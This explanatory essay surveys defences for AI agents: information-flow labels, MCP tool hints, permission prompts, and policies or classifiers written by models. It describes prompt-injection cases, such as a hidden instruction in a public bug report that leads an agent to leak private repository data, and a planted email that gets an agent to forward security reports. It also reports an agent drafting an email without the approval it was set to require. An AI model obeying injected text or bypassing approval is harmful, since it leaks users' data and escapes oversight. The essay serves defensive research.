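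In *GitLost*, Levi describes a leak of this kind, which the security firm Noma disclosed in July 2026. An outsider posts a bug report with hidden instructions to an organisation's public repository. An agent reads the report and reveals data from the organisation's private repositories.

With the minimum set to approved, the filter should remove an outsider's report before the agent sees it. The attack therefore needs a workflow that either runs without the filter or admits strangers' reports, as one that sorts public bug reports must. Once the agent has read the report, the integrity rule offers no further protection. GitLost is best understood as a test of what happens when an agent has to read untrusted text and nothing enforces secrecy, not as evidence that the filter failed.

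Restricting the agent to the public repository would have helped. Whoever writes a workflow can set that limit, but by default the agent can read every repository its access token covers. Noma had proposed that GitHub add a note to its documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not done so when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported on the disclosure.

### FIDES in Microsoft's products

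Microsoft's FIDES enforces both secrecy and integrity labels. Microsoft added it to Agent Framework, a library for building agents, in May 2026, but only as an experimental feature. Developers have to turn it on and label their own data sources. Microsoft recommends it for agents that combine untrusted input with powerful tools, such as those that send email or spend money. It advises developers to skip it for prototypes and for agents that can do nothing worse than give a wrong answer.

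Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. When a user sets the `FIDES_IFC` flag, the agent applies FIDES's checks before it calls certain tools on GitHub's MCP server. The feature does not yet cover the server's other tools, and it does not support other MCP servers.

GitHub's MCP server can supply the labels itself if the user adds a setting. It marks files and bug reports from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. These labels are coarser than the ones in Agentic Workflows, which gives accepted code changes in a public project the highest trust level. The MCP server marks the same code as untrusted. When a developer asks Copilot CLI to work on an open-source project, reading the project's own code will therefore taint the agent's context.

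### Three jobs for each tool

Most MCP servers send no labels. To include them, Microsoft published a gateway that sits between an agent and its servers and adds labels to the data passing through. For each tool on a new server, a developer has to do three things:

1. Specify the structure of the tool's results, so that labels can refer to particular parts of them.
2. Write a Python function that works out the labels on the results from the labels on the tool's inputs.
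3. Write a policy that says when the agent may call the tool, or choose one of the policies that come with the gateway.

Microsoft's example of a policy, for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel, shows what the third job can involve. If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, the policy allows the message. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and removes everyone who already has permission to read the message's contents:

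missing = members − permitted readers.

The agent can post the message if everyone in the channel may read the data in it. If a channel includes Alex, Priya and Marco, but only Alex and Priya may read the sales figures in the message, then `missing = {Marco}`, and a person has to decide whether the agent can post it. Whoever writes such a policy has to know how the tool identifies channels, how to list their members and what the company considers a leak.

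A company with 50 tools would need 50 descriptions of results and 50 Python functions, and would have to choose or write a policy for each tool. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) cites a published list that already had more than 16,000 MCP servers in July 2025, and a server can offer many tools.

Ntousakis tried to reduce the labelling work in SAMOS, another gateway for MCP. A developer gives each tool only two required labels, one for the secrecy of the data it reads and one for the secrecy of the places it writes to. Each label is either high or low. The tool for reading files on GitHub is hard to label this way because it opens both public and private repositories. Either the tool must report the right label each time it runs, or the developer must split it into two tools. Ntousakis still considers manual labelling the main limitation of SAMOS and hopes that software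 will eventually infer the labels from source code and tool behaviour.

### Tools without labels

With so many tools, developers will leave some unlabelled, so the default for those tools matters. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had four optional hints about tools since March 2025. When a server omits a hint, the standard defaults to the worst case, according to a 2026 post by its maintainers.

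| Hint | What it states | Assumption if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted, so a forgotten label can go unnoticed. MCP's defaults assume the opposite, so a forgotten label should cause an unnecessary approval request, which gives someone a reason to add the label.

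The effect of MCP's cautious defaults depends on the client, the program that connects an agent to MCP servers. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. The closest thing to a widely available control based on the hints is the read-only mode for GitHub's server, which about 17 percent of the server's users turn on. The defaults in MCP and FIDES are not exact opposites, because MCP's hints describe what a tool does, while FIDES's labels describe the data it returns.

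Microsoft suggests connecting them through a gateway, which could mark anything from open-world tools as untrusted and anything from tools that require a login as private. It could always allow tools that only read and stay within a closed system, and ask a person to approve destructive ones. No one would have to write a function or a policy. A tool with no hints would count as open-world, so its results would be untrusted, which is safer than Agent Framework's default. But an agent that used many such tools would soon have an untrusted context and need approval for much of its work.

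### Servers that label themselves

The SEP-1913 proposal would extend the hints in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to cover how trustworthy and sensitive data is. GitHub and OpenAI wrote it together after their own products ran into gaps in the existing hints. In March 2026 it was one of five open proposals for new hints or similar features, and the MCP documentation still listed it as a draft in July.

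The main objection to the hints is that servers label their own tools, so a malicious server can describe a tool as read-only and have it delete the user's files. When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the standard requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

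Despite this objection, a company that runs both its agents and its Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can rely on the labels it has written, although it may get some wrong. The objection is much stronger for someone who installs an unfamiliar server from the internet. The MCP maintainers say most clients don't yet distinguish between these cases and treat installation as a sign of trust. They advise developers who need a guarantee to use sandboxes or network controls.

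GitHub's integrity filter largely avoids the problem because GitHub, not the person who writes a bug report, assigns the report's label. GitHub bases the label on its own records of who belongs to the project, which the project's maintainers already trust it to keep. A server that returns web pages or email from strangers has no comparable records.

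## 2025–2026: Permission prompts and policies written by models

Someone who asks an agent to book a flight has probably never written down which websites may see their passport number, and the agent's developer cannot know which ones they would allow. Products have mostly left such decisions to the user, who allows or refuses each action. More recently, some have let another model decide.

### Prompts on Windows and Android

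Windows Vista showed a confirmation prompt whenever a program requested administrator rights. Microsoft reported in 2008 that consumers approved 89 percent of these prompts, and 91 percent after the first service pack. In its laboratory tests, only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared. Microsoft worried that people were answering out of habit, and Windows 7 showed fewer prompts.

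Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list, and that 3 percent of online survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant. In a 2015 field study by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues, 36 phone users said they would have liked to block over a third of the requests their apps made.

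Most programs that ask for permission have a legitimate reason to, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Testing whether people read the prompts requires including a dangerous request among the harmless ones.

### Prompts in coding agents

Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Code, its coding agent. Users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command at some point. Only 143 refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

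Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the decline during a session is consistent with approval fatigue. By June 2026, 62 percent of real users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

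A sandbox can reduce permission prompts while still limiting what the agent can do. Commands run freely within chosen folders and network addresses, and the agent asks only when it needs to go outside them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported 84 percent fewer prompts in the company's own use. However, the built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* warns that the agent's file tools and MCP servers run outside it, and that a sandbox with network access can still leak any data the agent can read.

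*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most either interrupted the user often or let a model decide in ways the user could not inspect. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. In the Claude chatbot, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval".

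Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set permissions. Twelve kept the user's work low, 11 expressed policies formally and 12 avoided relying on a model for enforcement, but none did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

Newcomers struggle even with an agent's ordinary messages. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, and identified the amount of communication as one of five main barriers.

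### Predicting the user's answer

Software would not need to ask users for permission if it could predict their answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed about 200 people in the United States requests from an imaginary assistant, such as a request to share passport details with a travel service. OpenAI's o3-mini then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of people who had answered similarly.

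The predictions were 85.1 percent accurate, but a program that allowed every request would have been right 69 percent of the time, because participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data. Without any earlier answers from the user, the model's accuracy was 66.9 percent, slightly worse than allowing every request. The data also left out every case in which the participant wanted to be asked again, and those were probably the hardest to predict. For the 26 percent of requests where the model was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but the user would still have to answer the rest.

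Even a perfect predictor of people's data-sharing decisions would copy their mistakes. When the assistant asked for data it did not need, participants who thought the data was necessary shared it 78 percent of the time.

Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a model to check whether the user has authorised each action. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so an instruction on a web page cannot reach it directly. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

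The UCLA survey of products in April 2026 found none that compared an agent's actions with the user's request. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off.

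### Conseca and policies for a single request

A classifier judges each action separately, and nobody can read its decisions in advance. Alternatively, a model can write a policy before the agent starts, and ordinary code can enforce it. Progent and Conseca both work this way. Progent uses a solver to check whether a proposed policy adds permissions. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tests Conseca, a Google prototype, on an agent that handles files and email.

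Conseca gives the policy-writing model the user's request, descriptions of the tools and some context that the developer considers safe, such as the names of folders and the addresses of known users. The model does not see the contents of emails or files. Suppose Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. In simplified form, the model writes:

```
send_email:   allow when the sender matches "alice",
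              the recipient matches "@work.com"
              and the subject matches "urgent"
delete_email: never allow
```

It also gives a reason for each rule. The agent then reads the emails and proposes actions, and a short program checks each action against the policy. If an email leads the agent to propose deleting the inbox, the program blocks the action. The agent gets the reason it was blocked and can try something else.

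The agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and 14.0 with no policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked this for every task except one that told the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. These are early results from a small set of invented tasks and an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

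The example policy also contains a mistake. The model's stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the rule accepts any address containing "@work.com", including those of strangers at the company and even `boss@work.com.example.net`. The rule about subjects, by contrast, is too strict, since it would stop Alice's agent from answering an urgent email with the subject "Server down".

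### AgentSpec and the 70.96 percent figure

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for rules that last longer than one request. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One rule for a household robot applies whenever it is about to pour a liquid, and stops it if the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. With human-written rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test, and its completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

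OpenAI's o1 then wrote the rules instead, including the code that checks their conditions. Its rules stopped 95.56 percent of dangerous tasks for the robot and 87.26 percent of risky programs for a coding agent. They prevented five of eight traffic violations in a driving simulator.

*AgentSpec* also gives a recall of 70.96 percent for the robot's rules, but this figure may mostly reflect rules that were too strict. Recall normally means the share of dangerous cases that a system catches, and *AgentSpec* had already defined the 95.56 percent as that share, so the two figures cannot both be recall in the usual sense. The lower figure came from a test that added safe tasks, which are needed to measure wrongful blocking but not to count missed dangers. *AgentSpec* itself attributes the lower figure to missed dangers, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* concludes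 from it that the model missed nearly 30 percent of the necessary constraints.

The examples include both kinds of error. One rule did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. Another banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant. For the coding agent, o1 tended to protect only the sensitive files named in its examples and overlook similar ones.

### What each kind of error costs

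| System | Dangerous or unwanted actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted permissions (Wu and colleagues) | 15.2% of what users would refuse | 14.8% of what users would allow |
| AgentSpec, household robot | 4.4% of dangerous tasks | Unclear |
| AgentSpec, coding agent | 12.7% of risky programs | Not reported |
| Claude Code's classifier | 17% of 52 real actions that went too far | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |

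The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they show why a single accuracy figure is not enough. If an agent wrongly sends someone's passport number to a dishonest website, nobody can retrieve it, whereas if it wrongly withholds the number, the user has to answer a question or book the flight by hand.

Wrongful blocks still matter because harmless actions are much more common. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. The first, which is fast and cautious, would by itself block 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The second rechecks the blocked actions and reduces that rate to about 0.4 percent, but raises the share of real overreaching actions that get through from 6.6 to 17 percent. When a harmless action is still blocked, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. Anthropic considers the 17 percent a substantial improvement for people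 who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

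Wrongly blocking an action is sometimes no safer than wrongly allowing it. In the driving tests, the collision-avoidance rule written by o1 made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. The human-written rule adjusted the car's following distance and made it yield earlier.

### Models writing access policies and labels

Recent models have largely mastered the syntax of access policies. *Reparo* (2026) had models write policies from software repositories and gave them the error messages from a validator, a program that checks whether a policy is well formed. After repairs, 99 to 100 percent of the policies were valid. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's eight remaining invalid statements in the policy language Cedar came from one repository, where the error messages did not show how to fix the problem.

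A policy can pass a validator and still be wrong, for example by letting everyone read everything, so *Reparo* also compares the policies' decisions with independently generated tests. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which models wrote access policies for Amazon's cloud services. The policies tended to allow too much, largely because the instructions were vague.

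The evidence for SELinux is less direct. *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (2025) trained conventional classifiers to detect violations in SELinux policies. It left to future work the use of language models to explain violations and help turn security goals into detailed rules.

Information-flow labels have the same division between automated and human work. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) describes a type system that still requires programmers to write every label, because labels that can change as a program runs are hard to infer. Designs for agents automate more of this work. *GIF* (2026) assigns labels with simple heuristics and estimates which pieces of text most influenced a proposed action. It highlights those pieces for a language model, which allows or refuses the action. The model makes the declassification decision that Jif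 left to the programmer.

Two other designs limit the effect of a model's mistakes. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can point out text that suggests data is sensitive, but it cannot approve the data's release by itself. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent use unlabelled tools and tracks which data has an unknown label. A classifier can later supply the label, but only up to a ceiling that someone set beforehand. For example, if the ceiling for web pages is "untrusted", no classifier can mark a web page as trusted, however convincing its text.

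### Could AI remove the annotation burden?

*Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse et al., 2026) argues that many security techniques failed to spread because they required too much labour or rare expertise, and that AI agents could supply both. Administrators often switch off SELinux or AppArmor instead of adapting the supplied policy. An agent could watch an application run, work out what it needs and write a policy for that machine. Agents could also suggest where a large program needs declassification, or where to add sandboxing code, a task that took Firefox's developers much manual effort.

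This would address several failures of the older systems. An agent could have adapted Fedora's strict policy to each customised machine, or questioned why the Tetris game in the AppArmor study tried to read the password file. But *Rising From the Ashes* is a position paper and reports no experiments. Its limitations section says that agents' output needs verification and that agents can be attacked.

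Ciocarlie and colleagues also point out that agents are well suited to finding ways to exploit software because it is easy to test whether an attack works, whereas other security tasks may lack such a test. In policy writing, running the program only tests whether the policy is too strict. If it is, the program fails and the agent can correct the rule, but a policy that is too loose causes no failure until someone attacks.

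A better model also cannot recover information the user never gave. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the example of "fix this bug", from which a policy writer cannot tell which files or systems the agent may change. The agent can ask before it starts, and the paper cites a study in which asking for clarification improved success on programming tasks by up to 74 percent. The paper proposes finding these ambiguities during planning, when the user is already thinking about the task, so that fewer questions interrupt the work later.

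Hostile text is harder to deal with. Conseca keeps it away from the model that writes the policy, but that model then cannot determine which actions to allow when a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user or passing on a sanitised version of the email. An attacker could also hide an instruction in the trusted context, for example in a long email address. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that the planning model still reads everything, so an attacker who takes control of it could make it choose a series of actions that each comply with the policy but together cause harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca checks actions only one at a time, so a policy that allows one email would also allow a thousand. They propose rules that cover whole sequences of actions.

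Someone must also decide whether the finished policy is right. The UCLA researchers suggest that models draft policies for people to edit, or translate plain-language rules into formal ones that code can enforce. Reviewing a draft takes less work than writing SELinux rules, but people may approve it as automatically as they approve prompts. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. Many of the rejected plans were probably rejected for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections suggest that people do read a proposal when it describes the whole task.
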